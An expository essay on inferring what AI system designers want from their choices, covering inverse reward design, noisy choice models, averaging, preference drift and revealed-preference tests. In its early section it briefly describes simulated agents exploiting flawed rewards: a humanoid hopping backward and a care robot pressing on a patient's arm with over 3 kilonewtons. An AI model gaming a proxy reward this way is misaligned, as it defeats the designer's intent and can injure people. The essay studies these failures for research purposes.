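# Inferring What Designers Want from Many of Their Decisions

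## What it means to infer intent from decisions

To infer intent from decisions is to work out what someone wants from what they choose. Economists use the term revealed preference for deducing what people prefer from what they pick. Artificial intelligence researchers use a similar method called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a person's behavior and searches for the goal that would best explain it. This is a practical problem for people who build AI systems, because they rarely manage to write down in full what they want a system to do. But they make many choices from which it might be inferred, including demonstrations, corrections, ratings, comparisons between two outputs, and the scoring rules they write for training.

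Here, a *designer* is a person or group whose decisions shape an AI system's training or instructions. A *decision* is any observed choice that carries evidence of what the designer wants. Her *intent* is the set of aims and trade-offs she would stand by, and her decisions express it imperfectly. She need not make every decision herself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of model outputs, annotators often stand in for the designers. Coyne (2026) calls this role *extension* in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

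### The written reward and the intended one

Most of this research assumes a reinforcement learning setting, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An *environment* defines the actions available in each state and the probabilities of what follows from them. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state. A *reward function* gives a number to each outcome or action, and training searches for a policy with a high total reward.

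The mathematics takes the reward function as given, but a person has to write it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore distinguishes the *true reward*, which would capture the designer's intent exactly but which nobody observes, from the *proxy reward*, which the designer wrote.

The reward function a designer writes can differ greatly from what the designer wants. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) used published reward functions for self-driving cars to compare two drives: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Of the nine functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher score. The paper also calculates each function's break-even point, the number of kilometres per collision at which driving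 and staying parked score the same. Even under the strictest function, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver would score at least as well as staying parked. One of the nine functions came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. For the others, it is hard to believe that any designer would stand by the trade-off.

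Newer examples are similar. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid that can earn most of the reward for walking by hopping while facing backward. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

This is partly because of how people write rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. In this process, a designer writes a function, trains a system with it, looks at the result and adjusts the function. The final function mixes what the designer wants with whatever helped one particular algorithm learn.

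Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a written reward function should be treated as an observation about what the designer wants, not as its definition. Their method, inverse reward design, infers the true reward from the written one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this idea to every kind of feedback by treating each decision as a choice from a set of options. A comparison offers two visible options, while a demonstration is chosen from everything the person could have demonstrated. When someone switches a robot off, the alternative was to let it continue, so the act is evidence that she preferred stopping it to whatever it was about to do. However, the observer often has to guess the set of options, and will read too much into a designer's choice if that guess includes options she never considered.

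### What "stable" requires

Intent is stable if the same trade-offs hold across occasions, wordings and situations, though the designer's choices can still vary. A designer who sends a robot by the short route on Monday and the long one on Tuesday may want the same thing on both days, if the available routes were different.

*The Construction of Preference*, by the psychologist Slovic, gives the standard conditions for preferences to hold across different wordings. Description invariance means that a preference does not depend on how someone describes the options. Procedure invariance means that it does not depend on how someone asks about it, so a person who picks A over B should also put a higher price on A. Unless both conditions hold, Slovic notes, no one can represent the person's preferences as maximizing anything.

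A person's intent can stay the same across occasions while their behavior changes. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person acts close to optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption fails for someone who is still learning how the environment works. Such a person acts poorly at first and well later, but pursues the same reward throughout.

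Of the three, stability across situations is the hardest to define, because some trade-offs should change with the situation. Knox and colleagues observe that driving culture and values differ by region, so a good reward function for a car might need the region as an input. The trade-offs can still be stable if they depend on the region in a consistent way. If every new situation had its own trade-offs, decisions in one would not help predict decisions in the next.

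### A robot's route

Suppose a designer chooses routes for a delivery robot in a building full of people. She values a route at *w* times its distance from people in metres, minus its duration in minutes. So *w* is the number of extra minutes she would accept to keep the robot one metre further from people. An observer knows this rule except for the value of *w*, and sees her make three choices.

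| She chose | She turned down | Price of the extra metre | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min at 2 m | 8 min at 1 m | 2 min, accepted | *w* is at least 2 |
| 10 min at 2 m | 14 min at 3 m | 4 min, declined | *w* is at most 4 |
| 13 min at 3 m | 10 min at 2 m | 3 min, accepted | *w* is at least 3 |

In the first row, the chosen route has the value 2*w* − 10 and the rejected one has *w* − 8. If the chosen route's value is at least as large as the rejected one's, *w* is at least 2. The other rows limit *w* in the same way, and together the rows place it between 3 and 4.

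Suppose instead that she had faced the first pair three times and answered the same way each time. Each answer would give *w* ≥ 2, so the second and third would add nothing to the first. Values of 2.1 and 50 would fit her answers equally well. Her actual answers narrowed the range because the price of a metre changed between pairs.

Jeon and colleagues note that, when reward is a weighted sum of features with more than one unknown weight, a comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. Shi and Knox (2026) build on this in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, inventing pairs of outcomes so that each question cuts through the middle of the region that remains possible. They write that their procedure will never "ask the same (preference) question twice". The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but only logarithmically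 with the precision.

This efficiency makes mistakes hard to detect. Each question splits the region that is still possible, so either answer will agree with all the earlier ones. If the route designer had misread the second pair and would really give five minutes for a metre, her answer would have wrongly ruled out everything above 4. Later questions would all concern smaller values, and her honest answers would push the estimate up to just under 4 without ever contradicting the mistake.

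### Allowing for error

To make room for slips, researchers replace the inequality with a probability. The usual choice is the *logit choice rule*, also known as the softmax or Boltzmann rule, under which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(choose *a*) = exp(β·V(*a*)) / Σ exp(β·V(*b*))

Here V(*a*) is the value of option *a* to the person, the sum runs over every option *b* in the set, and β is the *rationality parameter*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that the person chooses at random when β = 0 and always takes the best option as β goes to infinity. In that limit, the rule reduces to the inequalities in the table. With only two options, the probability of choosing *a* over *b* is 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(*a*) − V(*b*)))), which for a given β depends only on the difference in value.

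Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, traces the rule to Luce's 1959 choice theory, with independent derivations in economics and information theory. Its central assumption is that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. This assumption fails when some options are near-duplicates. Pitis gives the example of eleven equally good responses from a language model, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The rule assigns about 91% of the probability to the ten paraphrases combined and about 9% to the one distinct response, although the real choice is between two ideas.

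In the route example, the two routes in the first pair differ in value by *w* − 2. With *w* at 3.5 and β at 1, the designer picks the wider route about 82% of the time. Repeating the choice now gives information about *w*, because the share of wider routes depends on the size of the difference. *Human irrationality* (2021) supports this with a theoretical analysis in which choices that follow the logit rule can reveal more about a reward than faultless choices do. The claim that repetition narrows nothing therefore holds only for a designer who never slips. Even when the designer does slip, the share alone doesn't determine *w*. A share of 82% means that β(*w* − 2) is about 1.5, which fits *w* = 3.5 with β = 1 and equally well *w* = 2.3 with β = 5. More generally, Pitis points out that choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the reward. The route example fixes the scale by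 counting each minute as one unit, but β remains unknown.

*Bayes' rule* says how to combine such evidence. It multiplies the probability that each candidate value had beforehand by the probability of the observed choice if that value were correct, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(*w* | choice) = P(choice | *w*) · P(*w*) / Σ P(choice | *w′*) · P(*w′*)

The sum runs over all the candidate values *w′*, and the result is the *posterior*. How much the observer can infer from three decisions depends heavily on β, which represents how careful they assume the designer is. Suppose *w* could be 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5, each with an initial probability of one quarter. If β is 5, the three choices in the table raise the probability of 3.5 to about 85%. If β is 1, they raise it only to 37%, and 4.5, which the inequalities had excluded, has a probability of 33%.

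### Four ways a single decision can mislead

*Random error* is variation with no fixed direction, such as a misread number or a moment of inattention. It is common. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews decades of experiments in which people face the same choice between gambles more than once. Almost everyone switches at least once. The logit rule predicts switching mainly when two options are close in value. In the experiments, people do switch almost exclusively on questions where neither option is clearly better, but the gap in expected utility poorly predicts which questions those are.

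*Ambiguity* remains even when the designer makes no mistakes, because many aims are consistent with the same choice. After the first route choice, every *w* from 2 upward is still possible. The assumed form of the rule may also be wrong. If the second metre of distance can be worth more or less than the third, the three choices show that the third metre is worth between 3 and 4 minutes, but only that the second is worth at least 2. Omissions from written reward functions are ambiguous too. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward that leaves out passenger experience. Read literally, it implies that the designer doesn't care about a jerky ride, though the designer may have forgotten the passengers.

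*Bias* pushes many decisions the same way. If the designer's screen shows durations in large type and distances in small, she may give distance too little weight in every choice, and the inferred *w* will come out too low each time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) introduces the subject with the Linda problem, a well-known laboratory case. People read about a politically active philosophy graduate, and most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Horter and colleagues point out that a fixed β treats all departures from the true reward as uniform noise, so a shared mistake like this one is learned as if it were a preference.

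Experts also have biases when they write reward functions. Booth and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world where it had to keep itself fed but could eat only when it was not thirsty. Of these, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted. A recurring cause was that they graded each state and action by how good it looked at that moment, while the algorithm adds up rewards over time. For instance, if the reward for not being thirsty is too large, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink. An observer who took such reward functions at face value would misread many experts' intent in much the same way.

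The last possibility is that there is *no settled preference* to find. Slovic describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino with two bets, one offering 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips, the other 2 chances in 12 to win 79. Players chose each about equally often. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% priced the long shot higher, and so did 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet. Slovic takes such reversals as a sign that people often construct a preference when asked for one.

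Later work, however, found that most reversals came from people overpricing the long shot, which looks more like a bias caused by asking for prices than an absence of preference. Reversals also disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but it is unclear whether those markets revealed preferences people already had or trained people to form them.

Inconsistent choices are also hard to interpret. In an experiment that Agranov and Ortoleva describe, 71% of participants gave different answers to the same question, even though they had been told it would be repeated several times in a row. Forgetting cannot explain that, and a change of taste within a minute seems unlikely. Agranov and Ortoleva argue that many people randomize on purpose, perhaps because they cannot rank the options. They add that preferences also change and people also make mistakes,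 so inconsistent answers have at least three possible explanations.

A designer who chooses 10 minutes at 2 metres over 8 minutes at 1 metre may value distance highly or only just enough to make that choice. She may also have misread the screen, been influenced by its layout, or had no preference until she was asked. An observer who sees only that decision can't distinguish between these cases. Many of her decisions provide more evidence, including any contradictions between them. When does the pattern across those decisions reveal a stable intent better than a single decision does, and when does it fail?

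## How averaging many decisions removes random error

Averaging deals with only one of the four problems that make single decisions misleading. Over many decisions, random errors tend to cancel out, but bias and ambiguity can remain. How much an observer gains from more decisions depends on how much of the error is random and whether the errors are independent, meaning that a slip in one decision doesn't affect the chance of a slip in the next.

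### Votes, averages and sums

Suppose a designer compares the same two routes several times, with long enough gaps to forget her earlier answers. She picks the route she really prefers 70% of the time, and her errors are independent. An observer who follows the majority of her answers will be right whenever more than half of them are. For five answers, the chance of this is the sum of the chances of three, four and five correct ones:

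10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

| Chance that one decision is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

The last row applies to a designer who is wrong more often than right, perhaps because the screen pre-selects the worse route. In that case, seeing more decisions makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

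The same logic applies to quantities. If the designer states how many minutes an extra metre is worth to her, and her answers scatter around the true figure with standard deviation σ, the average of *n* independent answers has standard deviation σ/√*n*, so halving the error takes four times as many answers.

Psychologists use a related formula to work out how reliable a sum of several acts is. Suppose an observer rates many designers on how cautious they were in one act, and again in another, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of *r*. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the correlation to expect between the sum of *n* such acts and the sum of *n* others:

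r(n) = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Each act can be modeled as a stable part plus an independent error. Adding up *n* acts multiplies the variance of the stable part by *n*², but the variance of the error only by *n*. If the correlation between acts is 0.2, one act predicts the next poorly, but the sum of five acts has a reliability (the share of variance due to the stable part) of 0.56, and the sum of twenty has a reliability of 0.83.

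*Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* reports that Epstein (1979) showed, for several kinds of response, that reliability rises as one combines more occasions. It adds that many passing influences can make responses on single occasions inconsistent. Rushton and colleagues (1983) apply the same principle to 12 areas of developmental research where negligible correlations had been a recurring problem, from the stability of personality to the link between attitudes and behavior. They argue that combining many examples averages out measurement error and shows the underlying relationships more clearly.

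However, these correlations usually describe differences between people. Even if twenty acts reliably separate cautious designers from hasty ones, some designers may be very consistent and others erratic, and we can't tell which are which from the group's correlation.

### Errors that decisions share

Errors are rarely independent in practice. A designer who makes fifty comparisons in one tired afternoon, or who misremembers how fast the robot moves, will make related mistakes. If the errors of any two decisions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

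σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

This follows from a standard result that Dawes uses in a footnote to *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The sum of M variables, each with a variance of one, has a variance of M + M(M − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between them. Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average.

As *n* grows, the second part of the formula shrinks toward zero, while the first stays the same. The variance therefore can't fall below ρσ², which is what 1/ρ independent decisions would give. At ρ = 0.2, no number of decisions can reduce the variance more than five independent ones would. Twenty-five decisions are equivalent to about 4.3 independent ones, and a hundred to about 4.8.

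An observer can remove much more random error by spreading the decisions over several days. Suppose that errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.2 and that errors on different days are unrelated. Averaging fifty decisions from one day then reduces error as much as averaging 4.6 independent ones, while averaging ten from each of five days reduces it as much as averaging about 18. Varying anything else that might cause a shared mistake, such as the screen layout, helps for the same reason.

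An observer may not be able to detect a shared error from the decisions alone. If the designer's screen always makes distances look small, her decisions will agree and any measure of reliability will be high. The Spearman-Brown formula counts whatever the decisions have in common as the stable part, including a shared mistake. An observer can use it to tell whether another twenty decisions would give a similar result, but not whether that result is what the designer wants.

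### Models of a judge

If much of the variation in a person's judgments is random, a formula that imitates her general approach without her slips might do better than she does. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the ratings from the 11 scores. The regression used none of the actual diagnoses, so any information it contained about the patients' conditions came from the psychologist. Goldberg then compared the psychologists' ratings and the regressions' predictions with the diagnoses.

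On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' predictions correlated 0.31. The improvement was small, but 86% of the models did better than the person they imitated. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, 72% still did better.

The *lens model equation* shows where the gain comes from. It splits a judge's accuracy, r_a, into a linear part and a remainder:

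r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

Here R_e measures how well the best linear formula predicts the truth, and R_s measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between the parts of the truth and the ratings that the formulas leave unexplained, so it captures any nonlinear skill. The model's accuracy is G·R_e. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) explain in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that this amounts to assuming the judge uses the information with perfect consistency, so that R_s is 1.

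For Goldberg's average psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46 and R_s was 0.77. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Because the psychologist is inconsistent, the linear part of their judgment contributes only about 0.24 to their accuracy, and the rest of their judgment adds roughly 0.05. Replacing a person with a model removes random error but also loses any real skill that a linear formula can't express, and in this case the error mattered more.

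Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists had a similar effect. Their average rating had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a model of that average had a correlation of 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the model could remove little more, and it also left out the non-linear part of the ratings.

#### Did the models recover the judges' own weights?

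The models may not have recovered each psychologist's true policy from noisy behavior. Dawes tested this by comparing models of judges with linear formulas whose weights were random, except that each had the right sign. For each of five tasks, Dawes and a colleague generated 10,000 such formulas. They also tried giving every piece of information equal weight. The table shows average correlations with the correct answers.

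| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

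The models did better than the judges in every task, but random weights did about as well as the models overall, and equal weights did better. So the models' success is not evidence that they captured the judges' particular trade-offs. The judges' main contribution was knowing which information mattered and in which direction.

This is a serious limitation for inferring intent, because the aim is to find the trade-offs. One designer might give distance from people twice the weight of speed, and another might do the reverse. If the two features are uncorrelated across the available routes and vary equally, the designers' scores for the routes will have a correlation of 0.8. An observer could mistake one designer's weights for the other's and still predict most of their choices. The mistake would matter when an AI system searched for the highest-scoring route, because the two designers may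 want very different routes.

Models of judges do not always outperform the judges. Dawes describes a study by Libby (1976) in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and the models of them 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their models. But some of the ratios had very skewed distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models did better than their officers. Whether a model does better than the person can therefore depend on how well its form suits the way people use the information.

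Later reviews support the general finding. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined the results of many such studies and found that models of judges were more accurate than the judges. In a talk on the results, they conclude that this holds for both novices and experts, though they evaluated only linear models. The advantage was larger where there was an objective standard of accuracy than where the standard was subjective or a test score. A designer's intent is probably closer to the subjective cases, because we can check it only against what the designer would stand by, not against an objective standard such as a diagnosis.

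A model will also reproduce any mistake the judge makes consistently. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information and weight it wrongly, a model of their judgments will weight it wrongly too.

### What the errors reveal

Averaging treats a designer's inconsistency as error, but as the route example showed, how often she picks an option can also be evidence of how much more she values it. This evidence gives only a rough estimate. If she picks one route 20 times out of 25, the estimated difference in value, multiplied by her rationality parameter β, is about 1.4, plus or minus about 1. If she picks the same route all 25 times, the calculated difference is infinite, so it can't be used as an estimate.

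Response times might help in such cases. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, cite the well-established finding that people choose more slowly and less consistently when two options are close in value. If the designer chooses the same route every time but hesitates over one pair and not over another, the options in the first pair are probably closer in value. But response times also include the time spent reading the screen and pressing the button, and people tend to speed up as they get used to a task. An observer would have to allow for both before treating a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference.

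All this assumes that inconsistency comes from noise, but Agranov and Ortoleva argue that many people randomize on purpose. If a designer's choices are noisy, picking A 80% of the time means that she prefers A. If she is randomizing on purpose, she may want the 80:20 mixture itself, in which case a system that always chose A would get her intent wrong.

#### The evidence on deliberate randomization

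One argument for deliberate randomization was that differences in expected utility poorly predicted when people switched. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues re-examined the 2017 experiment behind that claim. The experiment divided pairs of gambles into easy and hard ones. Average payoffs differed by $15 to $60 within the easy pairs and by at most $7.25 within the hard pairs. The original statistical analysis included the labels "easy" and "hard" alongside the difference in expected utility. Since the labels already contained most of the information about how far apart the options were, they left little for the utility difference to explain.

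They then filled the gap with an experiment in Zurich, in which 103 participants faced 37 pairs of gambles four times each, in random order. The researchers estimated how each participant valued gambles from that person's choices in 20 other pairs, so they avoided explaining choices with utilities inferred from the same choices. Participants gave the same answer all four times in 81% of cases. They were less consistent when the estimated values were closer, and the average closeness of a pair was strongly related to how consistently people answered it (a rank correlation of 0.71).

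The relationship was much weaker for individuals. Across all pairs and participants, the difference in expected utility accounted for only about 5% of the variation in consistency, so an observer should be careful about inferring an exact strength of preference from one designer's answers to one pair.

The same participants later saw each pair again and could choose a mixture, such as a 75% chance of the first gamble and a 25% chance of the second. They mixed in about a quarter of cases. If their earlier inconsistency had been an attempt to produce these mixtures, someone who wanted 75:25 should have picked the first gamble three times out of four. The earlier choices matched the chosen mixture in only 15% of the cases where people mixed.

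An exact match is a demanding test, because someone who randomized each choice separately would often miss the intended proportion by chance. Still, if participants had chosen this way, roughly 40% of these cases should have been matches. In 61% of these cases, the participant gave the same answer all four times, so most of the people who liked a mixture when offered one had apparently not been trying to create one.

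In another experiment, 221 participants could pay for a coin flip to decide for them. They took that option 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never did. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomize when the option is explicit. They also accept the evidence of deliberate randomizing when questions are announced in advance and repeated in a row, although they suggest that participants may have felt invited to vary their answers. When repetitions are unannounced and widely spaced, noise seems to explain inconsistent answers better than deliberate randomizing does. An observer who wants to learn from errors should therefore space the repetitions out.

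### Choices and stated values

Inconsistency between answers to different kinds of question, like the reversals in the casino experiment, is harder to attribute to noise. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) ask how much of this inconsistency would remain if people had stable preferences but expressed them with error. They distinguish choices, in which a person picks one of two options, from valuations, in which a person states the amount that would make two options equally good.

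They collected 323 earlier experiments that compared choices with valuations. In 72% of them, the share of people choosing the safer option was larger than the share whose valuations favored it. Stable preferences imply equal shares only if choices and valuations are equally noisy, which there is no particular reason to expect. Researchers had nonetheless usually taken any difference between the shares as evidence against stable preferences.

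Suppose an extra metre is always worth 3.5 minutes to the route designer, and she is offered one in exchange for 3 minutes. Suppose also that her errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes when she chooses and half a minute when she states a value. She will accept the trade about 60% of the time, while about 84% of her stated values will be above 3 minutes. The two figures differ by 24 percentage points even though her preference never changes. If the errors are symmetric, stable preferences require only that both figures fall on the same side of 50%.

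For groups of people, the test needs further assumptions about how preferences vary. Under the strongest assumptions that O'Donoghue and colleagues used for this comparison, 45% of the 323 experiments fell outside the range that stable preferences allow. Many of those were close enough to the range for chance to explain the difference, and the researchers could reject stable preferences in only 20%. When they assumed only that each person's errors were symmetric, the rejection rate fell to 3%. So most of the experiments that made preferences look unstable are compatible with stable preferences and ordinary error.

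Comparing two percentages is a weak test, so this does not show that the preferences were stable. O'Donoghue and colleagues had better data from 424 other experiments, in which the same people had both made choices and given valuations. These experiments formed 84 groups, each about one gamble offered against several alternatives. Assuming that preferences and errors are normally distributed, the researchers tested whether the average preference was the same in choices as in valuations. They rejected that hypothesis in 77% or 82% of the groups, depending on the estimation method.

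The direction of the failures depended on the problem. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the others. People tended to be more cautious in choices when comparing a guaranteed amount with a gamble that had two possible outcomes, and more cautious in valuations when the gamble had three. There was no clear direction when they compared two gambles.

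The rejections might partly reflect wrong assumptions about the errors, since the valuations were not symmetric around their average. But if the differences are real, they are a problem for averaging, because a hundred choices of one type would share the same distortion, and an overall average close to zero would hide it. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both choices and valuations, which at least lets an observer notice when the two disagree.

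They also found that choices were roughly twice as variable as valuations. If the underlying preferences are the same, an average of choices needs at least four times as many observations to be as precise as an average of valuations. Designers of AI systems often rely on comparisons because these seem easier to answer than requests for a number. These results concern only gambles with money, but they suggest that the easier question may give less precise answers.

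### Decisions that improve with practice

So far, every decision has counted equally, but people often become more consistent as they go along. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, gave 308 people in the UK and Germany 15 menus of two to four gambles, and showed each menu five times. Participants got no feedback. They could avoid choosing at a small expected cost, so the experiment did not force them to express preferences they lacked.

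In the last round, a single fixed ranking of the gambles could explain all the choices of 57.5% of participants. For 40% of participants, the choices also fit expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. Both shares were nearly twice as high as in the first round, and people also chose faster. Since nobody had told them anything new, the most likely explanation is that they were working out how to apply preferences they already had, or settling on a rule they found acceptable. Either way, Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that an analyst might be justified in focusing on the later choices.

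About a quarter of participants were consistent with one ranking in all 75 decisions, if the ranking could include ties. Around half of these people were indifferent between at least two of the gambles. Someone who values two options equally can switch between them without making an error or changing her mind. However, Dohmen and Gerasimou quote a warning from 1959 that if researchers treat every inconsistency as indifference, they will probably find indifference everywhere.

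Practice may also create preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied this using a task nobody had experience with, being paid to listen to unpleasant noises. The noises differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned. The 84 students formed four groups. The first read descriptions of the noises, and the second also heard them. The third chose between pairs in which one noise was clearly better, and the fourth between pairs with a real trade-off. All the students then compared ten new noises in every possible pair.

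Preferences stabilized fastest in the group that had faced real trade-offs. Two further studies found that making a choice, and choosing repeatedly, also stabilized preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that people construct their preferences when they are new to a subject and develop stable ones with experience.

A designer's first decisions in a new area are less reliable evidence of her intent, because they contain more error and because she may not yet have had the intent that later decisions express. If she had the same intent all along and only her errors have shrunk, the early decisions still deserve some weight. The standard method is to weight each decision by the inverse of its error variance, so a decision whose error has twice the standard deviation counts a quarter as much. If she formed her intent along the way, the earliest decisions may deserve no weight.

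### The cost of old data

Even an experienced designer's intent can change. Old decisions then reduce random error but also pull the estimate toward what she used to want. A simple model shows how many to keep. Suppose that her intent is a single number, such as the value of an extra metre in minutes, and that it takes a small random step between one decision and the next. The steps have variance τ², and each decision reveals the current number with an error of variance σ². If an observer averages the last *n* decisions to estimate what she wants now, the variance of the estimate's error is approximately

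σ²/n + τ²·n/3

The first part shrinks as *n* grows, which is the usual benefit of averaging. The second grows with *n* because older decisions reflect an older intent. The sum is smallest when *n* = √3·σ/τ, or about 1.7σ/τ.

If σ is 2 minutes and τ is 0.1 minutes, averaging about the last 35 decisions works best, with a typical error of 0.48 minutes. Averaging only the last ten gives an error of 0.65 minutes, and averaging the last 200 gives 0.83 minutes, so an observer with 200 decisions would do better to average the last ten than all of them. Gradually reducing the weight of each decision as it ages works slightly better than the 35-decision average, lowering the variance by about 13%.

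The observer also has to estimate how fast the intent is drifting. In this model, the average squared difference between two stated values that are *k* decisions apart is 2σ² + *k*τ². Without drift, it would be the same at any distance. With the numbers above, it is about 8 for neighboring decisions and 9 for decisions that are a hundred apart. An observer would need a long record to detect such a small increase, but this much drift is enough that including most of that record in the average would make the estimate worse.

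A designer's priorities might also change suddenly instead of drifting in small steps. She might want the same thing for a year and then something different overnight, for instance after a robot injures someone. The best window would then start on the day of the accident, even if that left the observer with only a handful of decisions.

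## Testing whether one set of preferences fits all the decisions

Averaging assumes that a designer's decisions share a stable aim. Economists can test this assumption by checking whether any single ranking of the options could have led to every choice on record. They don't need to model the designer's errors or choose a formula for what she values. The standard test uses choices made within a budget, because the prices show what else the person could have bought.

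Suppose the route designer has ten hours a week to test her robot, and she always values an extra safety or speed test. The time each kind of test takes changes from week to week.

| Week | Hours per safety test | Hours per speed test | Tests she ran | Hours used | Hours the other week's tests would have taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 safety, 2 speed | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 safety, 4 speed | 10 | 8 |

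In week 1, she could have run week 2's tests in eight hours and used the remaining two hours for a third safety test. She turned that down, so she must value four safety tests and two speed tests more than two safety tests and four speed tests. In week 2, she could have run week 1's tests and used the spare two hours for a third speed test. She turned that down too, so she must also value the two safety tests and four speed tests more, and no fixed ranking can fit both choices.

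### The consistency axiom and Afriat's theorem

Economists call a combination of goods a bundle. If someone buys bundle xᵢ at prices pᵢ, she spends pᵢ·xᵢ. She *directly reveals* that she prefers xᵢ to another bundle xⱼ if xⱼ would have cost no more at those prices, and she does so strictly if xⱼ would have cost less. If she directly reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C, she indirectly reveals one for A over C, and longer chains work the same way. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, requires that if she reveals a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ, directly or through a chain, she never directly and strictly reveals a preference for xⱼ over xᵢ.

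In 1967, the economist Sidney Afriat proved that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if the person could have been maximizing one utility function. This is a function that gives every bundle a number, with higher numbers for better bundles. Afriat's method gives each choice two numbers, a utility level Uᵢ and a positive value λᵢ for a little more budget, such that for every pair of choices

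Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ · pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ)

For the two weeks of testing, this requires U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. If a record satisfies GARP, suitable numbers always exist. We can then define a function whose value at x is the lowest value of Uᵢ + λᵢ · pᵢ·(x − xᵢ) across all the choices, and this function explains every choice.

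### What a consistent record leaves open

Many utility functions usually fit the same consistent record. Suppose the designer had run six safety tests and two speed tests in week 2. That choice also takes ten hours, and it doesn't conflict with week 1, when the same tests would have taken 14 hours. Now suppose that in a third week every test takes one hour and she has seven hours. Running three safety tests and four speed tests would contradict week 1, when she could have run that combination but chose four safety tests and two speed tests. But she could run anywhere from four to seven safety tests, and spend any remaining hours on speed tests, without a contradiction. The observer can't tell from her first two choices which of these combinations she would prefer.

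A utility function that fits her choices may also have little to do with her intent. If she always ran equal numbers of both tests because that was easiest to schedule, her choices would satisfy GARP and fit a utility function that counts only the kind of test she has fewer of. Read literally, that function means she sees no value in an extra safety test without a speed test to match. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that people whose choices look like utility maximization often follow simple rules instead.

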